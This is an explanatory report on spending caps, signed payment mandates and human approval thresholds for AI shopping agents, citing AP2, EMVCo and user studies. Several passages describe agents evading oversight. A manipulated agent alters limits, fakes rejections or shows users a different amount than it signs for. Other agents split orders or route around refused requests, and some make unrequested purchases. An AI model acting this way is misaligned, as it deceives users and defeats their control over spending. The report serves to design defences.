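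In the basic version of x402, the seller receives exactly the amount the software signed for, so a tip or delivery charge can't be added later. But the buyer has no card issuer to ask for the money back, so limits applied before payment matter more.

A wallet service can enforce spending limits by holding the signing key and refusing to sign any payment that would exceed them. Fireblocks' controls for x402 payments enforce a separate limit for each agent this way. An agent with its own copy of the key can bypass the limit by signing payments itself. The service also needs to reserve money for payments in progress, as a card budget does.

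Alternatively, the user can keep the money in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract stores the limit and the running total and rejects any transfer that would exceed the limit. Because the blockchain processes transfers in order, two payments cannot both use the last $5. The agent cannot change the limit without the owner's key. However, a mistake in the contract's code could put the money at risk, and each transfer may carry a fee.

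The user can reduce the number of transfers by letting the contract release a small allowance to a separate account that the agent pays from. If the contract releases $5 every day and the agent spends nothing for ten days, a thief who steals the account's key could take $50. If the contract instead adds only enough to bring the balance back to $5, the thief could immediately take only $5.

Cards and stablecoins can also share a budget. FluxA's *Agent card payments compared* describes the company's own product, in which one wallet funds both single-use cards with fixed amounts and stablecoin payments through x402. An agent with $100 in such a wallet can spend at most $100 in total across the two.

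For tiny payments, the total cap matters far more than the per-purchase cap. Suppose an agent pays one cent per request and a fault makes it send ten requests a second. It would spend $8,640 a day without ever exceeding a five-cent per-purchase cap. A total cap of $5 a day would stop it after 500 payments, in 50 seconds.

The per-purchase cap still protects against a sudden price increase. If the seller started charging $1 per request, an agent with only the $5 total cap could spend its daily budget in five requests, but the five-cent cap would block the first one. A user can set the per-purchase cap a little above the usual price and base the total on how much the task is worth.

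## Writing limits into card-network payment mandates

The office-supplies firm's $50 cap is a setting on a virtual card. The card's issuer enforces the cap but has no record of what the firm asked the agent to buy. A mandate provides this record in a signed file of the conditions the user agreed to. The agent presents the mandate with the purchase, so the merchant, the wallet and the card network can each check whether the purchase meets those conditions.

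The signature makes later changes to the conditions detectable. Software computes it from the mandate's contents with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If a manipulated agent changed a $200 limit to $900 after signing, the signature would no longer match the mandate. The signature cannot block a payment, so whoever checks the mandate has to refuse the purchase. The card's own limits still matter in case nobody checks.

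Google released version 0.2 of AP2, whose rules are public, in April 2026. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the record into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. The merchant therefore doesn't need to see the payment limits, and the payment firms don't need to see the items. A hash links the two mandates. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

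### When the user approves the finished cart

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes what happens when the agent has found the $135 running shoes and the user is there to approve them. The merchant prepares and signs the cart. The agent drafts two closed mandates, one for this cart and one for a payment of $135, and sends them to a "trusted surface". This is a screen that runs on fixed code without an AI model, such as the user's banking app or a separate part of the agent's app. The user checks the purchase there and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.

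The agent then sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart. This check fails if the price or the items have changed since the user approved them. Before taking the money, the merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.

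Mandates add little when the user is present. AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job, because the user has seen the finished cart. Mandates are more useful when the user is away.

### When the user is away

For an unattended purchase, the user has to sign before the agent has found anything to buy. The agent first states its interpretation of the user's request. The user then signs open mandates, which contain conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds a purchase that meets those conditions, it writes and signs the closed mandates itself and presents both sets.

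The agent needs its own signing key. The open mandate contains the public half of that key, so a thief who copied the mandate from a log could not use it without the secret half. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests one design in which fixed code checks each closed mandate before signing it, which keeps the AI model from signing whatever a seller persuades it to sign.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a complete sample. The open mandate allows a payment of at most 20000 cents ($200) to a shop called Demo Merchant. The linked checkout mandate allows one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The mandates are signed on 28 April 2026 and expire exactly one hour later. Thirteen seconds after the signing, the agent closes the payment mandate for 19900 cents ($199). The amount, the shop and the link to the checkout mandate all fit the open mandate, so the wallet should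 accept the payment. Six seconds later, the agent closes the checkout mandate for the merchant.

A $201 purchase would fail, as would a $199 purchase at another shop or at the same shop two hours later. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. An hour is enough to buy sneakers that are on sale now. A user waiting for a price to drop may need a mandate that lasts several weeks, and the agent could misuse it throughout that time.

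Each closed mandate leads to a signed receipt. The payment processor sends the agent and the wallet a receipt with the result, a payment number and the mandate's hash, and the merchant issues another for the order. Receipts help enforce limits because AP2 allows the agent to reuse a single-purchase mandate only after a rejection. A manipulated AI model might claim a rejection that never happened, so AP2 requires the agent's software to protect the receipts from the model.

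If a merchant or wallet cannot check one of the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart. AP2 also requires anyone checking a mandate to treat an unknown type of condition as failed. A firm could invent its own type of limit, but companies that had not added support for it would refuse the firm's purchases under that limit.

### Who signs for the user

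A bank or another issuer can give the user a digital credential for signing mandates. One credential can authorize many agents, and merchants need to trust only its issuer. Alternatively, the agent provider can sign the mandate with its own key after the user confirms the conditions on the provider's screen. This is simpler to set up, but merchants and wallets then have to trust each provider separately.

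The sneaker sample uses a key labelled as the agent provider's. A signature made with that key shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with the user's own credential. The AP2 documentation requires the provider to keep its key away from the agent, because an agent that could use the key could grant itself permission.

Signing with the user's credential carries a different risk, that the user may see one amount and sign for another. In one example from the documentation, a shop sells a pet rabbit for $150. The agent sends the wallet the text for the confirmation screen, which includes "USD 150.00", and the mandate, which gives the amount in cents as 15000. If a wallet displayed the text without comparing the two, a manipulated agent could show the user $150 and collect a signature for $1,500. The wallet should therefore take the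 amount on the screen from the mandate itself.

### The limits a mandate can contain

The main conditions for a payment mandate are these:

| Condition | What it limits | What the wallet or network checks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | One payment | The amount is within the range and in the same currency |
| Budget | All payments under the mandate | The new amount plus earlier ones stays within the maximum |
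| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay | Enough time has passed, and the number of payments is within the maximum |
| Allowed payees | Who gets the money | The payee is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account pays | The card or account is on the list |
| Execution date | When the payment takes place | The date is within the window |
| Reference | Which checkout mandate applies | The hashes match |

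The amount range is AP2's per-purchase cap. It applies to the whole payment, including delivery and tax, so a maximum of 15000 cents ($150) would block the $140 shoes that cost $157.20 in total. A user who wants to allow $150 before delivery has to sign a higher maximum.

The range can also have a minimum, which could catch a suspiciously low price, such as $20 for the $199 sneakers. The currency must match, so a mandate in dollars does not cover purchases in euros. The wallet checks the amount before payment, so the excess that card rules let some merchants collect could still push the final charge above the range.

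AP2 identifies payees by an ID, a name and optionally a website. Its schema (the list of fields and their formats) requires the ID, but its example payee list gives only a name and a website. A wallet that compares only names might accept a fake shop using a real shop's name, so it should compare the ID or a verified web address.

The agent can hide the other shops on the payee list from whoever checks the mandate, which protects the user's privacy. In the sample, it cannot hide the amount limit in the same way, because the limit is in the same block of data as the payee list and the agent has to reveal both or neither.

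The checkout mandate can list the exact products. Suppose the user wants red or blue shoes plus one pair of socks. A cart with only the red shoes fails, and so does one with both pairs of shoes. A seller could not add a $20 gift card, even if the total stayed under the amount limit. However, the agent has to know the product IDs when the user signs. AP2 has no standard condition for a category such as groceries, so the nearest substitute is a list of supermarkets.

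The execution date is separate from the mandate's expiry. A mandate that expires in an hour could authorize a payment dated two weeks later if that date is within the window. If the agent gives no date, AP2 treats the payment as immediate, so the wallet should compare the current date with the window.

### Budgets that never reset

AP2's budget caps the total of all payments made under a mandate for as long as the mandate lasts. The recurrence condition has settings such as daily, weekly and monthly, but these control how much time must pass between payments and do not reset the budget.

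Suppose a user wants to allow $300 of groceries a month and signs a mandate with a budget of $300 and a monthly recurrence. The agent can then shop only once a month, and the budget does not reset each month. If each order costs $70, the first four total $280, and the wallet should refuse the fifth.

The user can get closer to the intended limit by signing a separate mandate for each month, and could sign all twelve in January. Each would set a $300 budget, let the agent pay on demand and restrict the execution date to that month. This has the same drawback as any cap that resets on the first of the month.

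The office-supplies firm could write most of its limits into such a mandate:

- an amount range of up to $50
- a budget of $1,000
- payment on demand, with an execution date in the current month
- a list of its suppliers

The firm could not write its $200 daily cap or a limit of five orders a day into the mandate. A daily recurrence would allow only one order a day, but the firm's busiest day has four. The maximum number of payments applies to the whole mandate, so it can't limit orders per day. The firm would have to set the daily cap on the agent's card, where the issuer enforces it whether or not anyone reads the mandate.

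The rules for counting payments are also ambiguous. The maximum number must be "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If the maximum is 12 and the agent has already paid 12 times, a wallet that counts only the earlier payments will allow a thirteenth, while a wallet that includes the new one will refuse it. AP2 requires payments to be "sufficiently separated in time" but doesn't define whether a month means 30 days or a calendar month. An agent that paid on 31 January might be able to pay again on 1 February with one wallet but not with another.

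The budget rule requires the wallet to add each payment to the total after approving it. The rule has no step for subtracting that amount if the merchant later cancels the order or gives a refund.

### Cents or dollars

The schema for the amount range requires whole numbers in a currency's smallest unit, so 20000 means $200.00. But its example gives a minimum of 10.00 and a maximum of 100.50, which look like dollars. The budget field accepts any number and doesn't specify a unit, so its example of 1000.00 could mean $1,000 or $10.

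The maximum appears to be in cents, because the evaluation rule compares it with the sum of the payment amounts, which AP2 records in cents. Read that way, the example would limit the agent to $10, though a programmer who copied it would probably have meant $1,000. The readable version of the sneaker sample also mixes units, listing the price as 199.0 in the merchant's cart and 19900 in the payment mandate.

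Suppose the office-supplies firm wants a budget of $1,000, and one company's software writes the mandate while another's checks it:

| Unit used to write the budget | Number in the mandate | Unit used to check it | Cap in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 100000 | Cents | $1,000 |
| Dollars | 1000 | Dollars | $1,000 |
| Dollars | 1000 | Cents | $10 |
| Cents | 100000 | Dollars | $100,000 |

Somebody would soon notice a $10 cap, because it would block every order; the firm's cheapest costs $18. A $100,000 cap could go unnoticed for years because the agent normally spends $760 a month. A faulty agent could make 2,000 purchases of $50 before reaching it. The same hundredfold mistake in the amount range would raise the $50 per-purchase cap to $5,000. A $1,000 monthly limit on the card would still work, so it is worth keeping one.

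Software can catch some of these mistakes by rejecting numbers that are not whole. This would block 100.50, but 10.00 and 1000.00 might still get through because many programs treat them as whole numbers. Currencies without a smaller unit can also cause errors. In Japanese yen, 20000 means ¥20,000, but software that divides every amount by 100 would read it as ¥200.

The AP2 documentation was still at version 0.2 in late August 2026, and the 100.50 example and the budget field were unchanged. The FIDO Alliance is taking over work on the specification and may issue a correction. In the meantime, developers can test each wallet with two purchases. For a $1,000 budget, the wallet should accept $999 and refuse $1,000.01. Accepting the first rules out a $10 cap, and refusing the second rules out a $100,000 cap.

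### How Mastercard and Visa use the user's instructions

According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links the user's identity, instructions and resulting purchase in one log that the user, merchant and issuer can all consult. When the user is present, the log confirms that they approved the cart. When the user is away, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

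Verifiable Intent follows AP2's approach but is meant to work with other agent platforms, wallets and card networks. Like AP2, it limits the information each party receives. Mastercard published the specification and a first working version as open source, and planned to build the record into Agent Pay, its programme for payments by AI agents.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines relies less on a record that others have to check, because Mastercard itself enforces the firm's limits. In the protein-bar demonstration, Mastercard handled all nine payments, so it could add them up, which neither supplier could have done alone. Mastercard can enforce the limits this way only on payments made through the tool.

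Visa's purchase instruction, which the agent provider creates after the user has set up a passkey, serves a similar purpose to a mandate. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025) describes a process in which a customer submits a "purchase intent" and the agent responds with a list of matching offers. The agent retrieves the customer's payment token only after the customer has chosen an offer, so the customer makes the choice before any payment, as in AP2's user-present mode. A mistake in a written limit matters less when the customer chooses the offer, provided that they see the full price.

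A merchant that accepts several agents may have to support a different record for each, which the FIDO Alliance is trying to prevent. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent to a FIDO working group on payments, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users give agents permission. A common format is plausible because both card networks lead the payments group, but FIDO still has to review the contributions.

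### Who keeps the running total

Even a common format would not solve the problem of budgets that cover several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase, for $70, is within the limit, and the next two may be as well. The fourth could push the total over $300 even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

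A signature cannot reveal this. The user signed the $300 limit once, and the signature is just as valid for the fourth purchase as for the first. Someone has to keep track of the spending. Suppose the mandate allows two cards from different banks, and the agent uses them in turn at two supermarkets:

| Purchase | Card | Actual total | Total on card A | Total on card B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | A | $70 | $70 | $0 |
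| $85 | B | $155 | $70 | $85 |
| $95 | A | $250 | $165 | $85 |
| $65 | B | $315 | $165 | $150 |

The bank that issued card B sees only $150 of spending, so it has no reason to decline the fourth purchase. If each bank checked only its own total against the $300 budget, the agent could spend $600. The supermarkets cannot track the combined total either.

AP2 requires whoever evaluates a budget to track total spending, but it does not specify how several wallets should share one budget. Presenting signed receipts for the agent's earlier purchases would not be enough, because a receipt proves that one payment took place but not that there were no others. An agent with receipts for $70, $85 and $95 could present only the first two, and a fourth purchase of $65 would then appear to bring the total to $220 instead of $315.

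The rules against using one mandate twice do not solve this either. The AP2 documentation says only that wallets, card networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping purchases. Even a wallet that always rejected them could count only the purchases visible to it.

The simplest solution is to use AP2's condition on payment instruments to limit the agent to one card, so that the wallet or issuer behind that card sees every purchase. A user who needs two cards can split the $300 budget by signing a $150 mandate for each, though this blocks some purchases that the full budget would allow.

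### EMVCo's proposal for a shared record

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, the technical body that manages the standards for chip cards, released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents (EMVCo, 2026). Its main proposal is "Intent Services", a shared record where companies could register, look up and update a user's instructions before, during and after a payment. The draft describes the parties involved and the data they would need to register and retrieve.

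EMVCo concentrated on cases where instructions apply over time, including recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and events after payment, such as refunds. It sees the service as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. The signature would prove what the user allowed, and the service would hold the current state of that permission, including any changes since signing. In EMVCo's explanation of the draft, Clinton Allen, who chairs its task force on agent payments, also warns that the many competing standards could fragment the system.

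In the grocery example, the bank that issued card B could look up the mandate before approving the fourth purchase. It would see that the agent had already spent $250 and decline the $65 charge, which would bring the total to $315. If the supermarket later refunded the $95 order, the record could add that amount back to the budget.

The service would also have to reserve money for purchases in progress, or both banks could approve payments from the same remaining $50. EMVCo's announcement covers registering, retrieving and managing the user's instructions. It doesn't mention reservations or specify whether the service itself could refuse a purchase or would leave that decision to the issuer.

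The total would also be wrong if some companies did not take part. If card B's bank never reported that card's purchases, the service would count only $165 after the third purchase, and the agent would appear to have $135 left. EMVCo's proposal covers cards, so the total would also leave out stablecoin payments and bank transfers, and an agent that used those would need another limit for them.

A shared service would add a point of failure and a privacy risk. If it did not respond within the few seconds an issuer has to answer a request, the issuer would have to risk either declining a valid purchase or approving one that exceeds the budget. A central record of what people want to buy would also reveal more than the separate pieces of information AP2 gives to merchants and payment firms. The draft provides for "authorised retrieval" of the data, but the privacy risk would depend largely on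 who could obtain authorization and how much they could see. A bank would need only the remaining amount to enforce a budget.

EMVCo may also develop ways to identify the agent behind a payment and to mark the payment as made by an agent. Such a marker could help banks tell agents from cardholders. The running total would still be needed, because even a correctly identified agent can overspend.

EMVCo accepted comments on the draft until 30 September. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described Intent Services as a proposal. EMVCo presented the framework as a basis for possible specifications, and the consultation did not oblige anyone to adopt it. Even with specifications, banks and card networks would have to build the service and connect to it before a user could rely on one budget across several cards. Until then, a single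 card with its own $300 monthly cap is the safer choice for the $300 grocery budget.

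## Choosing the value above which a person must approve

A $50 cap on office supplies or a $300 grocery budget limits what an agent can spend, but the user may still want to review some purchases before the agent pays. An approval threshold determines which ones. If it is zero, the user has to review every purchase, and if it is very high, the user sees purchases only on the card statement. A sensible threshold is the value above which a person's review saves more than it costs.

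### Weighing a review against the loss it prevents

The calculation needs five quantities:

- x, the value of the purchase
- p, the chance that the purchase is wrong
- r, the share of the money the user would not recover
- q, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong purchase
- c, the cost of the review, which is mostly the reviewer's time

Without a review, the average loss on a purchase is p × r × x. A reviewer prevents a share q of that loss, so a review saves more than it costs when q × p × r × x is greater than c. The threshold is the value at which the two are equal, x = c / (q × p × r).

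Suppose a review costs $0.50, which is one minute for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. The agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, the user recovers half the money on those, and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. Review then saves an average of 0.8 cents per dollar of purchase value, so the threshold is $0.50 / 0.008 = $62.50. If tired reviewers catch only 30% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about $167. The 2% is an assumption, which a user can replace with the share of the agent's past orders that turned out wrong.

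For the office-supplies firm, reviewing the $120 toner order would prevent an average loss of $0.96, which is more than the $0.50 the review costs. Reviewing a $48 cable order would prevent an average loss of only $0.38. The firm's earlier arrangement, a $50 cap with separate approval for toner, is therefore close to the threshold the formula gives.

### What the formula omits

A single threshold makes sense only if all purchases are equally likely to go wrong and equally hard to undo. If the firm loses only 10% of the price when it returns a pair of shoes, the threshold for shoes is $312.50, compared with $31.25 for a non-refundable ticket. The threshold also depends on the merchant. It is $250 for a familiar supplier that gets 0.5% of orders wrong, but $12.50 for an unknown shop that gets 10% wrong.

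A bad purchase can also lose the buyer more than its price. A $15 charger can ruin a laptop, so x should be the possible harm where that exceeds the price. The formula treats one $1,000 loss as equal to a hundred $10 losses, although a household with little in the bank would find the single loss much harder to bear.

Waiting for approval can also cost money. Suppose an agent finds a cheap train ticket at 2 a.m. and the user wakes at 7. If there is a 10% chance that the price rises by $40 by then, the wait costs $4 on average, eight times as much as the review. Adding that $4 to c raises the threshold from $62.50 to $562.50. For such purchases, the user would do better to approve a maximum price in advance.

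Reviewers also refuse some good purchases. If they refuse 10% of them and each refusal costs $2, the average review costs about 20 cents more and the threshold rises to $87.

Finally, sellers can price goods just below an approval threshold, as they can with a spending cap, so purchases just under the threshold may be riskier than average.

### Small purchases that add up

With a threshold of $62.50, a faulty agent can place twenty $50 orders without anyone seeing them. The total cap would eventually block further orders, but a cumulative trigger brings in a person earlier. The firm could require approval for the next purchase, whatever its price, once the agent has spent $150 or made five purchases since the last approval. The approval screen should list those earlier purchases so that the firm can return any mistaken ones while returns are still possible.

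European payment law has a similar counter. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "strong customer authentication", in which payers prove their identity with at least two elements, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Banks may skip this check for a remote payment of up to €30, but only if the payer's earlier remote payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

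The counter excludes the payment in progress, so the payer can slightly exceed those figures. Under the €100 test, someone making €30 payments could make four, worth €120, because the first three total only €90. Under the five-payment test, the same person could make six, worth €180.

| Rule | Largest single payment without the extra check | Limit on earlier payments since the last check |
|---|---|---|
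| EU, remote payments | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| EU, contactless payments in shops | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| UK, remote payments | £25 | £85 in total, or five payments |
| India, recurring payments | ₹15,000 | None |

The UK figures come from *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator. Both the EU and UK rules let banks ask for the check at any amount.

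These rules mainly protect against thieves, so their amounts may not suit purchasing agents. The counter is still worth copying, because a faulty agent, like a thief with a stolen card, can make a string of small payments. Authentication also proves only who is paying, not that the user has looked at what the agent is buying.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued in April, lets recurring payments of up to ₹15,000 each go through without an additional check. The limit is ₹1,00,000 (100,000 rupees) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The customer must pass the additional check when setting up the arrangement and for the first payment. At least 24 hours before most later payments, the issuer must tell the customer the merchant, amount and reason, and the customer can opt out.

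The Indian rule sets no cumulative limit on these payments and exempts them from other limits the customer has set. A customer with a monthly card cap would therefore have to control recurring payments separately, for example by setting a maximum for payments of varying amounts, which the issuer must allow.

When public contracts above a certain value need a competitive tender, an official can avoid the tender by splitting one contract into several smaller ones. Economists who study procurement have found contract values clustering just below such thresholds. Splitting is even easier for software, which can place ten orders as easily as one. A cumulative trigger should therefore add up purchases from the same seller, even when they arrive as separate orders.

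### Triggers other than the amount

Some cheap purchases deserve a review because they are more likely to be wrong, or because they commit the user to more than the first charge.

| Trigger | Reason to ask | Comparable rule in EU payment law |
|---|---|---|
| New payee | The shop may be fake or unreliable | The bank must check the payer's identity when the payer adds a payee to a list of trusted ones |
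| Subscription | The first charge may be a small part of the cost | The bank must check when the payer starts or changes a series of equal payments |
| Non-refundable item | The user cannot recover the money | None |
| Changed price or payee | The user agreed to something else | Any change to the amount or payee cancels the approval |
| Unrequested extra | The agent has gone beyond the task | None |
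| Unusual spending | The agent may be faulty or manipulated | The bank must look for abnormal patterns before it skips a check on the ground of low risk |

The same regulation has a useful way of adjusting thresholds based on fraud. Banks may skip authentication for larger remote payments they judge low-risk, as long as their fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. They calculate the fraud rate over 90 days as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type. If a bank's rate exceeds the reference rate for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment until its rate has been at or below the reference rate for a quarter.

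An agent's threshold could depend on its error rate in the same way. The office-supplies firm would struggle to measure that rate alone, since 25 orders a month with a 2% error rate produce about one mistake every two months. An agent provider with thousands of customers could detect a rise in errors within days, for example after a model update, and lower every customer's threshold until it had fixed the problem.

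### What shopping agents ask users to confirm

In May 2026 Mastercard described most purchasing agents as being at a stage where they prepare a complete plan and a person authorizes the payment. By November, the better-known products still mostly worked this way:

| Product | What the user confirms |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase, after seeing the items, total and card |
| Google's Spark | High-stakes actions, including spending money |
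| Meta's Muse | Every purchase |
| Browser agents in Shopify's checkout | Every order |
| Stripe's wallet for agents | Every payment request |
| Robinhood's agent card | Every purchase, unless the user turns approval off and sets a monthly limit |
| Mastercard's agent card option | Nothing by default; the cardholder can insist on approval |

Most of these products ask the user to approve either every purchase or none. Few let the user set an amount above which approval is required, as the formula recommends. Asking every time is a reasonable start for a new product with an unknown error rate, but it becomes less useful once a user has approved dozens of correct purchases and stopped reading the screen.

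### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Human approval can fail even when the person is a professional and the amount is very large. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

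The trader checked one field to confirm the size. A price feed was down, and the software had used -1 as the price, so the field showed -58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, counts 65 of these as hard blocks and the rest as soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down.

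A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket was meant to warn of this kind of mistake. The warning appeared, but it could not show the basket's value because of the missing price data. The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second, much shorter pop-up then gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. It asked the trader to confirm them, and the trader clicked "OK".

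Citigroup's trading software suspended most of the orders but sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake. The trader cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after entering the order. Several share indices fell briefly, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, had received 284 alerts about the orders and escalated none of them. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

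The long list was badly designed, and the PRA found that traders could easily click through it. But the second pop-up showed the one number that mattered, and it did not stop the order either. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the incident. An agent's purchases need a hard cap as well as human approval, and the user should not be able to lift that cap by clicking "OK" on an ordinary approval request.

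### How often people approve bad requests

One trader's mistake does not show how often reviewers fail. Three studies of people supervising AI agents give some idea, although none involved real purchases.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests in email, document and procurement tasks. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. With a plain prompt, volunteers approved 55% of those requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt organized the same facts into a summary of the consequences.

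The last improvement is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the log and the summary could be zero. The volunteers were probably more alert than shoppers would be, because on average half the requests they saw were bad. A user has far less reason to look closely if only one purchase in fifty is wrong.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day that included shopping decisions. None of them worked in the software industry. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. The agent asked 34 of the participants about every action, and 12 of those 34 approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, while 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants were not spending their own money, which may have made them more willing to approve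 purchases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test of its coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

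The company published the figures to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a computer command is harder to judge than a price. Even so, the fall during long sessions matters for an agent that asks about every purchase.

The next table puts these results into the formula, keeping the review cost at $0.50, the error rate at 2% and the unrecovered share at half:

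| Reviewer | Bad requests caught | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer (assumed) | 80% | $62.50 |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 76% | $66 |
| Yan, $12 insurance, people asked about every action | 65% | $77 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 45% | $111 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $368 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $1,000 |

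The thresholds are only illustrations, since the tasks differed. But they suggest that a user who approves by habit gains little from reviewing ordinary purchases and has to rely on spending caps instead.

### Fewer prompts

People who receive too many prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, which some preferred to answering hundreds of prompts per session. Shoppers may also switch it on after a month of confirming grocery orders.

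Asking for approval less often can prevent more losses if it keeps the reviewer attentive. Suppose an agent makes 90 purchases of $20 and ten of $300 in a month, with the usual 2% error rate and half the money recovered. A tired user who reviews all 100 and catches 30% of mistakes prevents $14.40 of losses on average and spends $50 worth of time. A user who reviews only the ten large purchases and catches 80% of mistakes prevents $24 of losses on average and spends $5 worth of time.

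That example assumes that attention recovers when prompts become rarer, and Yan's results are a reason for caution. One group of participants set rules in advance to allow, ask about or never permit each type of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that was asked about every action. But they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison is exploratory because the participants' own rules determined which actions they saw. Eighteen actions may also be too few to cause much fatigue.

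Yan also found that 31 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for spending money. The rules did not include amounts, so nobody could choose "ask above $30". Offering that option would let cautious users keep control of large purchases without confirming every small one.

A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step. A shopper could approve a week's grocery list once, for example. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with. The EU regulation allows one approval to cover a batch of payments if the approval is specific to the total amount and the payees.

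Software can also review purchases first and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) found that screening by risk was the only method claimed to offer both fewer prompts and strong security, but that no commercial product used it. It also warned that blanket permission to skip prompts quietly widens what an agent may do.

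In August Anthropic made automated screening the default for many users of its coding agent. In Anthropic's own test, the screening software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic has not shown the same result for shopping, where a purchase may be wrong only because the user dislikes it. A seller could also try to manipulate the screening software, so the software should not be able to raise the spending caps.

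A user's habit of approving purchases is a poor reason to raise the threshold. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A wallet that raised the threshold after 20 approvals in a row might give the agent the most freedom when the user was paying the least attention. The wallet should instead count how many approved purchases the user later returned or disputed.

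### Better prompts, exact carts and expiry

A useful approval prompt compares the purchase with the request. For the running shoes, it could show the user's words, "under $150", beside the total of $157.20, with delivery and tax listed separately. It should also show the running total and earlier payments to the same seller, because the fourth $45 payment looks harmless on its own.

Such detail takes time to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the plain prompt and 33.2 seconds with the summary of consequences. If a person's time is worth $30 an hour, those decisions cost about 14 and 28 cents. If these times and the shares of bad requests caught carried over to shopping, a plain prompt would be worthwhile above about $30, and the summary would be the better choice above about $46. A wallet could therefore use a plain prompt for moderate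 purchases and a summary for expensive ones. Volunteers also approved fewer good requests with the summary (85.8%) than with the plain prompt (91.7%).

The approval must apply to the exact cart. EU law requires banks to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to tie the approval code to both. AP2 extends this to the items in the cart. Its trusted screen should take the figures from the mandate, not from the agent's description.

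An unanswered request should expire without a purchase. Suppose the agent asks at 11 p.m. to buy a $135 pair of shoes and reserves the money. If the user does not answer within, say, an hour, the software should cancel the request and return the $135 to the budget. The agent can ask again in the morning at the current price. Under India's notice system, silence counts as consent. That is reasonable for a recurring bill the customer has already authorized but risky for a purchase the user has never seen.

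A refusal should also cover later attempts to make a similar purchase. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. If a user refuses a $157.20 pair of shoes, a shopping agent might find the same pair elsewhere for $155, or split an order so that each part falls below the threshold. The wallet should record what the user refused and why, and send similar purchases back for approval even when they cost less.

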